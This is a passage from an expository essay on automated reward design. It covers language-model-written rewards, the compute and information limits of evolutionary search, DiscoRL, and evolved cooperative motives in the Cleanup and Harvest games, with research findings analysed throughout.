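Search quality also depends on the language model. Eureka performed worse when Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, though it still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks. *EvoNav* tried five models, and the robot's success rate ranged from 86.2% with GPT-4o-mini to 91.2% with gpt-oss-120B.

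Some of a model's knowledge may come from the benchmark itself. Ma and colleagues chose tasks whose code had appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 had probably seen little about them. Chang and colleagues used the same benchmarks in 2026 with Qwen3-Max, a much newer model. By then the human rewards had been public for years, and Ma and colleagues had promised to publish Eureka's too, so Qwen3-Max may have seen both. That would make the results a poor guide to tasks that nobody has written rewards for, though it would matter little to someone who only wants a good reward for one of these robots.

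A language model also suggests rewards that sound sensible but fail badly, as three of Kimi K2's 50 did. One gave a large bonus for a correct answer after at most 30 words of reasoning. The small model learned to write almost no reasoning and then a more or less arbitrary number, and it got 1,270 of the 1,319 questions wrong. Another subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it. The model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then had to guess. The third penalised reasoning longer than 400 characters, which cut off the reasoning on harder problems halfway. Ahmadi and colleagues could explain all three failures because the rewards were short programs with descriptive names.

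Readable code only helps if someone reads it closely. In the final version of Eureka's reward for the robot hand, the penalty for spinning the object too fast works backwards. It starts when the spin speed passes 0.5 and then shrinks as the speed increases, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5. A hand that spins the object slightly too fast would therefore lose less reward by spinning it much faster. People make such mistakes too. EvoNav starts from a simple reward with a term meant to encourage progress, but in the published code this term does not use the goal's position. It increases with the robot's distance from its starting point, in any direction.

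Neither mistake crashes a program, and an agent may still learn well enough. A search that selects only by score can therefore keep a faulty term as long as the other terms make up for it.

### Evolving, writing or both

These systems produce candidate rewards through a process that looks like writing. GPT-4 reads a description of the task, drafts a reward, checks how each term behaved in training and changes the one that seems wrong. Booth's participants worked in much the same way. The model's knowledge of rewards also comes largely from human writing. The patterns in EvoNav's final rewards, such as a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to a person, would be familiar to engineers in the field.

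Selection, however, works as it did in the older searches, and the program keeps the best rewards whether or not anyone can explain why they helped. The experiments suggest that these systems need both parts. Eureka's first attempts were worse than the human rewards on average, and it overtook them only after repeated selection and revision. Results were clearly worse when selection used the score alone, without the record of the separate terms.

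Eureka partly passes the earlier test for a real search, which was whether it can reward something the programmer hadn't thought worth rewarding. Ma and colleagues compared its rewards with the human-written ones on the Isaac Gym tasks and found that most correlated only weakly, with weaker correlations on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, so Eureka's reward tended to be high where the human reward was low, and agents still did much better with Eureka's. GPT-4 was therefore doing more than recalling the usual reward for a task. The formula that GPT-4.1-mini found is a milder example. It combines standard mathematical functions, but nobody had derived it from theory, and Chirra and colleagues had to work out afterwards why it helped.

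For ordinary engineering tasks, "evolving or writing" no longer describes the choice well. A programmer can write the first reward function, have a language model revise it, keep the version that performs best in training, and then correct it by hand. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from human-written rewards, this kind of combination did better than either method alone.

The mixture still needs a measure of success. In the robot and navigation studies it came from the benchmark, and Chirra and colleagues used distance from an expert's behaviour. Without an adequate measure, the language model can keep proposing rewards, but the program has no basis for choosing between them. Ma and colleagues tried using a person's judgement instead. They taught a simulated humanoid to run by watching it and telling GPT-4 what to change. They showed 20 people videos of this humanoid next to one trained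 with Eureka's best automatic reward. The humanoid trained with human comments ran a little more slowly, but a large majority preferred it, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

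## What nested training loops cost

Eureka could try 400 reward functions for each task because a simulated robot learns quickly on a graphics processor. The same procedure would take far more computation and time for an agent that needs weeks to train, and more hardware could remove only some of the delay.

### Compute and waiting time

The total cost of a search is a product of four numbers:

total compute = N · G · S · C

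N is the number of candidates per round, G the number of rounds, S the number of random seeds and C the cost of one training run. A random seed fixes the chance events in a run, such as the network's starting weights and the actions the agent tries. Two runs of the same candidate can turn out very differently, so a careful search trains each candidate under several seeds and averages the results.

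In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of how much scores can vary between training runs. They used evolution to improve the program by which agents learn, then trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Three runs with the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9. A search that trained each candidate only once would probably have discarded this program after a low score, or greatly overrated it after the high one. Extra runs reduce this error slowly, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many runs.

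Waiting time follows a different rule. With enough machines, all the runs in one round can happen at once. The rounds themselves have to follow one another, because the program needs the results of one round to choose the candidates for the next. If one run lasts T, then

waiting time ≥ G · T

For example, 16 candidates, 5 rounds and 3 seeds make 240 runs, and 48 machines can train a whole round at once.

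| Length of one run | Total machine time | Wait with 48 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 240 hours | 5 hours |
| 30 days | 7,200 days (almost 20 years) | 150 days |

One objection to evolving social instincts in AI is that the search would finish too late. A thousand generations of 30-day runs would take 30,000 days, or about 82 years, however many agents trained in each generation. Using more than 48 machines would shorten the search only if several of them could speed up a single run together.

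Some evolutionary programs have no fixed rounds and start a new candidate whenever a machine becomes free. This keeps the machines busy, but a chain of a thousand improvements, each built on the last, still needs a thousand training runs in a row. A designer can also train all 80 reward functions in a single round, which cuts the wait from five runs to one. But then no candidate can build on earlier results, and Eureka did worse when GPT-4 wrote all its candidates without seeing any results.

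### How little selection reveals

Learning which of 16 candidates did best gives a designer at most 4 bits of information, the equivalent of four yes-or-no answers, because 2⁴ = 16. Five rounds give at most 20 bits. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 doubles the compute for each round and adds at most one bit per round. If each round takes 30 days, a thousand rounds of 16 candidates would take 82 years and give at most 4,000 bits, enough to store about 500 characters of plain text.

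Luck reduces the amount further, since the best score may not belong to the best candidate. A search can collect more than 4 bits by using the whole ranking, as some evolution strategies do. Sixteen candidates can finish in about 2⁴⁴ different orders, which raises the limit to about 44 bits a round, though much of the order in the middle of the ranking will usually be noise.

Byrnes makes a similar calculation for the Evolved Transformer, a 2019 search for a better version of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The search covered an enormous number of designs by the field's standards, but specifying one takes only 385 bits, and the winning design fits into one readable diagram. Byrnes compares this with the human-written code that any such network needs, such as code to multiply matrices and move data between chips, which contains orders of magnitude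 more information. At 4 bits a round, 385 bits would take at least 97 rounds, or eight years if each run lasted 30 days. The search results may also have provided less than 385 bits of information, because some features of the winning design probably didn't affect its score.

Real searches can gain far less information per candidate than the limit allows. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search for loss functions, the formulas whose output a network is trained to minimise. Good ones appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. The search took only about three days on ordinary processors because the training environments were simple and the first population included existing human-designed algorithms. Byrnes calculated that the final loss function contained at most 104 bits of information, or at most one bit for every 190 to 480 mutations. Picking the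 best of 16 candidates could in principle give one bit for every four.

The limit applies only to what a search learns by selecting the best candidates. A reward function that GPT-4 writes may contain thousands of bits, nearly all of them from the code and text on which OpenAI trained the model. The search needs no training runs to get this knowledge, and selection only has to determine which of 16 plausible programs works best on a particular robot. Eureka's summaries of training also gave GPT-4 information that a ranking leaves out, such as which reward term never changed. A person who reads the training records also gets this information. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes predicts that programmers with very slow training runs would inspect each run, form a hypothesis about what went wrong and test it on a small scale, rather than wait decades for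 an automatic search to make its next few edits.

### Cheaper ways to test a candidate

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop every run early, but this favours candidates that do well at the start. If Singh and colleagues had stopped the agents in the harsher boxes world before the food appeared, every reward function would have had a fitness of zero, including the one that taught agents to practise on empty boxes.

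A designer can also search with small agents and then use the winning reward to train a large one. But that reward may not suit the large agent, just as the bonus in the worm world stopped helping once the bird could plan far enough ahead. Byrnes points out that the developers of the largest language models already have to extrapolate from smaller ones, because their biggest training runs are too expensive to repeat with different settings. This works for a learning rate, which they can track from one model size to the next. It would work less well for a reward whose effects appear only in agents above a certain level of ability, since developers wouldn't see those effects in the small models.

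Staged filtering gives every candidate a cheap test and saves the expensive one for those that do well. EvoNav's three stages are one example. Li and colleagues measured how much such a scheme saves. The programs they evolved had five parts, one of which could add a bonus to the agent's reward. These are the averages for one search on tasks in which simulated robots had to walk or run:

| Stage | Candidates | Steps per run | Seeds | GPU-hours |
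|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 230 | 50,000 | 1 | 37 |
| Second | about 18 | 200,000 | 2 | 21 |
| Final | 5 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 29 |

The whole search took about 87 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Li and colleagues estimate that giving the final test to all 230 candidates would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours.

The saving is only worthwhile if the early tests pick the right candidates. Li and colleagues compared the rankings for 466 programs and found a correlation of 0.73 between the first and final tests, and 0.80 between the second and final tests. They warn that the first figure is inflated because it pools several tasks, and programs for an easy task score well on both tests regardless of how they rank within that task. They also acknowledge that the first test can discard programs that learn slowly at first and do well later.

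Li and colleagues then compared the staged search with simpler ones. On four tasks with the SAC learning algorithm, the staged search reached an average normalised score of 0.784. A search that ranked the same number of candidates by the short test alone reached 0.728. Giving every candidate the full test reached 0.700, because the computing budget covered only 13 candidates. But with PPO, the full test did better than the staged search on both tasks. The simpler searches also lacked two other features of the main method, so the SAC results can't be attributed to the staging alone. Li and colleagues claim only that the staged search achieves similar quality with less computing.

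Instead of training an agent under every candidate reward function, a program can predict a candidate's fitness from the results of earlier ones, as AutoRL did. But searching for the highest prediction favors candidates whose fitness the predictor overestimates. Suppose 1,000 untested reward functions would all give a fitness of 50, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 82. If the program then trains an agent under that reward function, the result reveals the mistake, and one run has been wasted. If the program skips that run and uses the prediction, it keeps an ordinary reward function and records it as excellent.

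Searching while the agent trains saves the most time. A population that compares its members once a day can go through 30 rounds in a single 30-day run, while separate runs would need 30 months. The method favours rewards with quick effects, and it requires that each new version can use what the old one learned. Byrnes makes the second point about searches for a whole AGI algorithm, where people would first have to design a format for the agent's knowledge that every version could use, and would end up designing much of the algorithm themselves. A search for rewards avoids this problem because the agent's network keeps the same format when its reward changes.

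Gradient methods save even more. The Evolved Transformer search cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), because it had to train many networks from scratch. The gradient search in that paper cost about $1,250, and the evolutionary search needed roughly 874 times as many training steps. The cheaper search also found a slightly better design in three of four comparisons, but it had more trouble settling on a design when there were too many options. *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes the same weakness in three search methods that use little compute, which did no better or did worse when they had more designs to choose from. These older results are about network design, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards.

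Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between methods of searching for learning algorithms, so it is hard to say which method works best on a fixed budget.

### When automated design pays

Byrnes argues that automated design is the best choice for an algorithm that takes little compute to run and is too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second on a computer. It also has to capture far more details than anyone could write down, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, so programmers let a learning algorithm find those details.

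Byrnes thinks learning algorithms have neither property. People often run them for weeks on large clusters of computers, so each test is expensive. They also rest on fairly simple principles that people can think of and write down, for instance that things seen before are likely to appear again, or that large things consist of smaller ones. Byrnes expects AGI to be such an algorithm, and guesses that an early version would need at least weeks or months to learn about the world from scratch. An outer loop around it would get so few results that it could only adjust settings in a design that people had already written.

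Byrnes adds that an algorithm found inside a neural network would probably run slowly. To sort a list, for example, the network would have to multiply matrices, although the chip has much faster ways of sorting. He thinks this could make the evolved algorithm slower by orders of magnitude. A commenter on his post expected a well-chosen network to be slowed by much less than a factor of ten, but neither of them had measurements.

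Another commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring the research on evolving learning algorithms, citing Google's search for loss functions. One of its runs had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that people invented decades ago. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of formulas that could express known methods, and that using the result would still require thousands of lines of human-written code. This is a good answer to the claim that the search invented a learning algorithm by itself. It also makes his position hard to refute, since every search needs some code that people wrote.

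Byrnes also expects cheaper computing to change little. He thinks researchers will mostly use the extra computing for larger models and better training instead of larger searches.

Reward functions fit his argument only in part. A computer can calculate a reward almost instantly, but it has to train an agent to find out whether the reward is any good, so testing a reward function takes as much computation as testing a learning algorithm. It is less clear whether a reward function is too complicated to write by hand. Booth's participants had only four numbers to choose, but they still struggled to predict how an agent would respond, which can be found out by training one. So a search can also be useful for a short reward function, if its effects are hard to foresee and each training run takes little computation.

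When runs are expensive, the limit on information restricts what a search can do. Five rounds of 16 candidates give at most 20 bits, which is enough to choose one of 16 values for each of five weights, but not to discover a complicated reward function that nobody has thought of. Byrnes imagines a similar division of labour for AGI, in which people would write the innate drives and an outer loop might set their relative strengths.

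### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he knew of no state-of-the-art results from searching for a learning algorithm from scratch. Google DeepMind has since published a result that comes close. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., Nature, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method that learns the rule by which agents learn.

In Q-learning, people wrote the formula that corrects the agent's estimates after each step. DiscoRL replaces such formulas with a neural network, the meta-network. It receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and calculates what the agent should have done and predicted instead. The agent then adjusts its own network towards these targets. At first the meta-network has random weights, so its targets are useless.

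Many agents learn from the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The program improves the meta-network's weights with the kind of gradient method Zheng and colleagues used for rewards. After the search, researchers can freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games. They tested the resulting rule on two collections of games not used in the search, then added those collections to the search and produced a second rule. They tested both rules on further games, including NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents much larger than those in the search, and it improved when the search included more environments and more varied ones.

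Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the first rule reached its best performance after about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or 34.2 billion in total. The search for the second rule used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 60 hours, equivalent to 14 years on a single core.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tried the method on a small budget. He replaced the human-designed games with 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks, and used 616 GPU-hours and less than a hundredth of the original number of steps. In all 26 games he tested, agents that learned from his rule outperformed those that learned from an untrained meta-network. But DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm, beat his rule in 25 of them. He ran the search only once, so it is unclear whether more computing would have closed the gap.

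In the same study, Gaspard compared DeepMind's second rule with DQN on six familiar games. DeepMind's rule did better on two and DQN on four. His agents had small networks, received a short list of numbers instead of images, and trained for only four million steps. The comparison is therefore a poor test of DeepMind's claims, but it is a reason not to assume the rule is always the best choice. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the open question of how the rule performs when an agent has to cooperate with a teammate that is also learning. The answer matters for any attempt to develop social behaviour this way.

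DiscoRL is a serious counterexample to the view that people will always write the best learning algorithms. Oh and colleagues didn't write the update rule, and they had to analyse it afterwards to find out what its predictions meant. Some signalled that large rewards were coming. People designed much of the surrounding system, including the agents' networks and the method for improving the meta-network, but the outer loop determined more of the design than in the searches Byrnes had discussed.

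The result fits better with Byrnes's argument about computation. The agents in the search lived for 20 to 200 million steps, so 600 million steps per game allow only three to thirty complete lifetimes. If the program had only compared final scores, so few lifetimes would almost certainly have provided too little information to set the weights of a neural network. The gradient provided a correction for every weight without waiting for a lifetime to end. Selection among finished agents is as slow as he says, but his conclusion doesn't extend to every automatic search. The agents were also playing video games, which take little computation to simulate. The same method would need much more computation for a learner that took months to become competent, and the program would have difficulty tracing the effects of the rule over such a long time.

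Li and colleagues got a more modest result with a method that relies on human knowledge. They had a language model edit the code of existing learning algorithms, and the evolved versions improved on their starting points in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 39.8% when they started from their own version of SAC, but only 2.6% when they started from stronger public versions on nine of these tasks. Six of those nine gains were smaller than the variation between seeds. Many of the improvements used known techniques, such as a loss function that reacts less strongly to large errors. So there is stronger evidence that the search can repair a mediocre algorithm than that it can improve a good one.

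DiscoRL also had a convenient measure of success, because every game already came with a score. The search found a better way to learn from reward but did not change the rewards themselves.

### Repeating natural evolution

Evolution from scratch would start without a human-written learning algorithm. Natural evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence that way, and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 draft report how much computing it would take to repeat it. She multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons, somewhat more than 10¹⁶ seconds, by the combined activity of all the nervous systems alive at any moment, which she put at roughly 10²⁵ operations per second. This gives about 10⁴¹ operations, which would take a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, about three trillion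 years. Cotra used this figure as the highest of several reference points for the computing needed to train a transformative AI, not as a forecast of how much developers would use.

Later critics disagreed about whether Cotra's estimate is too high or too low. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected in 2022 that it counted the animals' brains but not the world they lived in. A computer would also have to simulate food, predators, weather and bodies, so the computation needed could be much greater. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that the resources a natural process used are a very poor guide to what an engineer needs, because evolution works without understanding and a designer who understands what they are building can skip most of the work.

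In 2021, a commenter on Byrnes's post gave a much lower estimate of 10³³ operations for an end-to-end search, raised from 10²⁸ because progress in the field had been slow. The same million chips would perform 10²⁸ operations in about four months and 10³³ in about 32,000 years. None of these numbers is reliable enough to plan with, and all of them cover only operations. Even if a developer had enough chips, each generation of agents would still have to live long enough to show how they turned out.

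## Evolving social motives in multi-agent games

An agent in the boxes world lives alone. When several agents share a world, some can do well at the expense of others, so whoever sets up a search for reward functions has to decide whose success counts as fitness. Researchers at DeepMind studied this problem in two small video games, Cleanup and Harvest. In 2018 they wrote a reward by hand that led agents to cooperate, and in 2019 they evolved rewards that worked about as well.

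### Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Any agent can also fire a beam that subtracts 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from its own (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*).

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field whose water comes from elsewhere on the map, and waste slowly builds up in that water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing above a certain level. Every game starts just above that level, so nobody gets an apple until some agent leaves the field to clean the water, for which it gets no reward.

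In Harvest, which has no waste, an empty spot can grow a new apple only if other apples remain within two squares of it. With three or more nearby, the chance is 5% per step, so a new apple takes 20 steps on average. With two nearby it takes 50 steps, and with one it takes 200. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but the patch never grows back.

Both games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose an agent in Cleanup gives up picking 1.5 apples to clean for a while. Its work makes five extra apples grow, and each of the five agents picks one. The group gains 3.5 apples, but the cleaner loses 0.5. An agent that learns only from its own apples will therefore learn to stay in the field, and if all five do this, there are no apples.

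Delay makes the problem worse. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch earns a reward immediately, while the resulting shortage comes later and affects everyone. Even where restraint would benefit the agent itself, its learning algorithm has to connect the shortage with something the agent did hundreds of steps earlier.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), agents run by a small language model destroyed all six patches in a version of Harvest by about step 200. After further training, they kept about 2.5 patches alive through step 400.

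Hughes and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, which is to reward every agent for the whole group's apples. They argue that an agent can then earn reward while doing nothing useful, and has trouble telling whether its own actions helped. The agents may also divide the work very unfairly. In a four-agent Cleanup game in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), a collective reward led one agent to spend most of its time cleaning while another took nearly all the apples.

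### A penalty for unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues instead gave each agent an intrinsic reward based on a model of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, and both sums are over the other agents j. The number eᵢ is a running total of agent i's rewards, in which each reward counts slightly less with every step. Hughes and colleagues needed it because two agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, so their rewards at a single step would be a poor measure of who was better off.

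The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues call these simplified models of envy and guilt, and they got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have nothing. With β = 0.05, it loses 0.05/4 · 40 = 0.5 at every step. If the total fades by 2.5% per step, eating one more apple eventually adds 2 to the agent's penalties, twice the apple's reward, as long as the agent stays ahead of everyone. It can reduce the penalty by eating less or by cleaning, which lets the others catch up.

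Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. Envy didn't help there, because an envious agent can fine the others but can't make cleaning more attractive to them. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly and envy helped a lot. A single envious agent among five could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

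Hughes and colleagues also tested why the penalties helped. When they delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. Both signals therefore seem to work partly by giving the agent an immediate consequence for something whose real harm comes much later, as the thirst penalty does in the hunger-and-thirst world.

Guilty agents are easy to exploit, and guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. It also doesn't work in every version of the game. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in its four-agent version, as did purely selfish agents.

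### When selection favours helping

Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce such an aversion to inequality. The simplest search would give each agent its own reward function, count the apples each agent collects, and copy the reward functions of the agents with the most. But in the cleaning example, a cleaner always gets 1.5 fewer apples than a free-rider in the same group. If the search keeps forming new groups at random, cleaners and free-riders have equally helpful partners on average, so free-riders collect more apples and the search copies their reward functions.

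Biologists have the same problem in explaining why animals help each other, and they have several answers. One is kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry copies of it. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

r · b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others and r is their relatedness to the helper. In the cleaning example, the cleaner gives up 1.5 apples and gets one back, so c is 0.5. The other four get one apple each, so b is 4. Cleaning pays if r is above 0.5/4 = 0.125. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 0.25, which is enough. First cousins are exactly at the threshold, and unrelated agents, with r = 0, are below it.

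In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule by evolving groups of simulated foraging robots. How altruistic the robots became depended on their relatedness and on the costs and benefits of helping. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an experiment of this kind with groups of ten small wheeled robots. A robot that pushed a small token to the wall gained one fitness point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to push and gave all ten a point. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones even though this reduced their own fitness.

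In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, researchers evolved 100 simulated robots for 500 generations, pairing each robot with either a random, unrelated partner or a clone of itself. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often. Robots with unrelated partners hardly helped in any of ten simulations, and they helped less than they would have by chance, so they were actively avoiding it.

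Another explanation is group selection, in which groups of cooperators do better than groups of free-riders and leave more descendants. Suppose one group in the cleaning example has four cleaners and another has one. The table shows what each agent gains from the cleaning, after subtracting 1.5 from the gain of each agent that cleaned.

| Group | Each cleaner | Each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| Four cleaners, one free-rider | 2.5 | 4 |
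| One cleaner, four free-riders | −0.5 | 1 |
| Average over both groups | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Free-riders do better within each group, but cleaners do better on average because most of them are grouped with other cleaners. Mixing the groups at random would remove this advantage.

Unrelated animals can also cooperate through reciprocity, where one helps another and gets help in return. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* distinguishes direct reciprocity, which requires the same two individuals to meet repeatedly, from indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation. Both require an agent to know something about its partner's past behavior.

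### Evolving the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, replaced the hand-written fairness formula with a small neural network and let evolution set its weights. Each agent learned from

rᵢ = rᵢᴱ + u(fᵢ)

where rᵢᴱ is the ordinary reward from apples and fines, and u is the network's output. The input fᵢ contains five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. In the main version, these are running totals of recent rewards that keep 97.5% of their value from one step to the next. The network has two hidden units, and written out in full it is

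u(f) = v₁ · max(w₁ · f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂ · f + b₂, 0)

Each of the two units multiplies the five inputs by its own five weights, adds the results and a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output weights v₁ and v₂ then determine how much each unit adds to or subtracts from the reward. In total, 14 numbers evolved, made up of ten weights w, two constants b and two output weights v.

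Suppose the first unit gives a weight of 0.25 to each of the other four players and zero to the agent itself, with b₁ = 0, v₁ = 0.1 and v₂ = 0. If the others have running totals of 8, 8, 4 and 4, the unit's value is 6 and the agent gets an extra reward of 0.6. The agent's reward therefore rises when others do well. With different weights, one unit could respond when the agent is ahead of the others' average, and the other unit when the agent is behind. The network would then approximate the formula for guilt and envy.

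Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 agents and ran 500 games at once, each with five agents from the population. The agents learned during the games, while population-based training copied and altered the more successful ones. An agent's fitness was its apples minus its fines, averaged over many games, and didn't include the intrinsic reward.

The experiments formed groups in two ways. Random matching drew the five players by chance. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, agents counted as cooperative if they had earned less than their group's average.

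They also tried a scheme with separate populations of policies and reward networks.

1. Draw five policies at random, and one reward network for all of them.
2. Let the five agents play, and train each policy on its own ordinary reward plus the output of the shared network.
3. Score each policy by what that agent earned, and the reward network by what all five earned together.
4. From time to time, replace weak policies with altered copies of better policies, and weak reward networks with altered copies of better reward networks.

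The shared network changes what selection favours. When every agent has its own reward network, a mutation can make one agent less helpful while it still benefits from the other four agents' help. But if all five use the same network, the mutation makes them all less helpful, so the group earns less and the network gets a lower score.

| Intrinsic reward | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
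| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | Same as above | Same as above |
| Evolved for each agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Evolved for each agent | Cooperators together | Very high | Very high |
| Shared, selected on group return | Random | As high as with matching | As high as with matching |

The figures are totals for the whole group. Without an intrinsic reward, the agents in Cleanup earned almost nothing. In Harvest, a group gets a total of 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Both successful schemes did as well as the hand-written penalty for unequal rewards.

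Matching cooperators together did not help agents without a reward network, so the agents needed both suitable partners and a social motive that selection could strengthen. Rewards that evolved individually under random matching barely helped, because they became selfish. Reciprocity could do little to prevent this, because an agent had only about an 8% chance of meeting any particular one of the other 49 agents in its next game, and agents could not recognise one another between games.

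Wang and colleagues also tested a version that gave the network the rewards each agent expected in the near future. With a shared network, this version did better than no intrinsic reward, but it was generally less stable and less successful than using past rewards. They suggest that the agents' predictions had to become accurate before a reward based on them could be useful.

### What the evolved rewards contained

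Evolution produced different rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights evolved to nearly zero, so most of the reward came from a single unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues think this more complex reward was perhaps necessary to stop agents from taking too many apples.

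In Cleanup, evolution therefore seems to have produced something closer to benevolence than to the guilt that Hughes and colleagues wrote by hand. A benevolent agent doesn't mind if one player does most of the cleaning and another gets most of the apples, as long as the total is high. That fits the results, since rewards tended to be less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the group did well.

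Other motives have also led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists several, including a reward for matching how "nice" the other players are and a reward for influencing what they do next. The paper's own agents mainly dislike having a worse reputation than the others. If agents with so many different motives can solve the same game, solving it is weak evidence that an agent has the motives that make people cooperate. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated societies, where agents with something at stake can develop non-human social mechanisms.

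### What people had to design

Cooperation in these experiments depended on a selection scheme that people had designed. One of Wang's conditions selected each agent's reward function by that agent's own success, with random partners. This was the closest condition to letting agents evolve together, and it failed in Cleanup. The researchers had to decide in advance what counted as cooperation in both successful schemes.

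With assortative matching, the researchers wrote a separate measure of cooperation for each game. The measure for Harvest is crude, because an agent that is bad at finding apples also earns less than average. With shared rewards, they scored the networks on the group's total, so concern for others came from the fitness function.

The evolutionary search set how much an agent should value another agent's apple and found different rewards for the two games, so nobody had to work these out by hand. But the hand-written penalty did equally well with only two numbers, which Hughes and colleagues had chosen by trying a range of values. The results are stronger evidence that evolution can tune a social motive than that it can discover that agents should have one.

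The experiment also doesn't show which part of the shared scheme mattered. The scheme gave all five players the same reward network and scored that network on the group's total return, and Wang and colleagues didn't test either change alone. They could have tested whether sharing was necessary by giving each player its own reward network but still scoring it on the group's return.

The agents also had the advantage of knowing one another's rewards perfectly, whereas a person can't know exactly how much someone else enjoyed an apple. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding noise, or replacing the exact numbers with something like a smile or a frown.

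*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed this advantage from hand-written motives. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same model to what it observes of the others. If eating an apple is good for the agent, it assumes that eating one is good for another agent too. The agents also use their own estimates of future reward, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off judged by current reward alone, even though apples will soon grow for it.

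In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards collected more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards collected the most in total, but nearly all of the extra apples went to one agent. So exact knowledge of others' rewards isn't always necessary for cooperation. However, every agent had access to the others' observations and actions during training, and the main experiments rewarded all agents for the same things. Estimates based on an agent's own rewards can be wrong when other agents are rewarded for different things.

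Selection on individual success can produce altruism if agents can see one another's motives. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, modelled agents with an inherited number δ between 0 and 1. An agent chooses its action as though its payoff were

(1 − δ) · own payoff + δ · partner's payoff

but its number of offspring depends only on its own payoff. Suppose two agents get 4.5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent with δ = 0.15 values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and cheating a cooperator at 0.85 · 5 = 4.25, so it cooperates with a cooperator. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0.15 · 5 = 0.75 and defecting at 1, so it defects. A selfish partner that knows this has a reason to avoid being seen as selfish, and agents with some altruism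 receive more cooperation.

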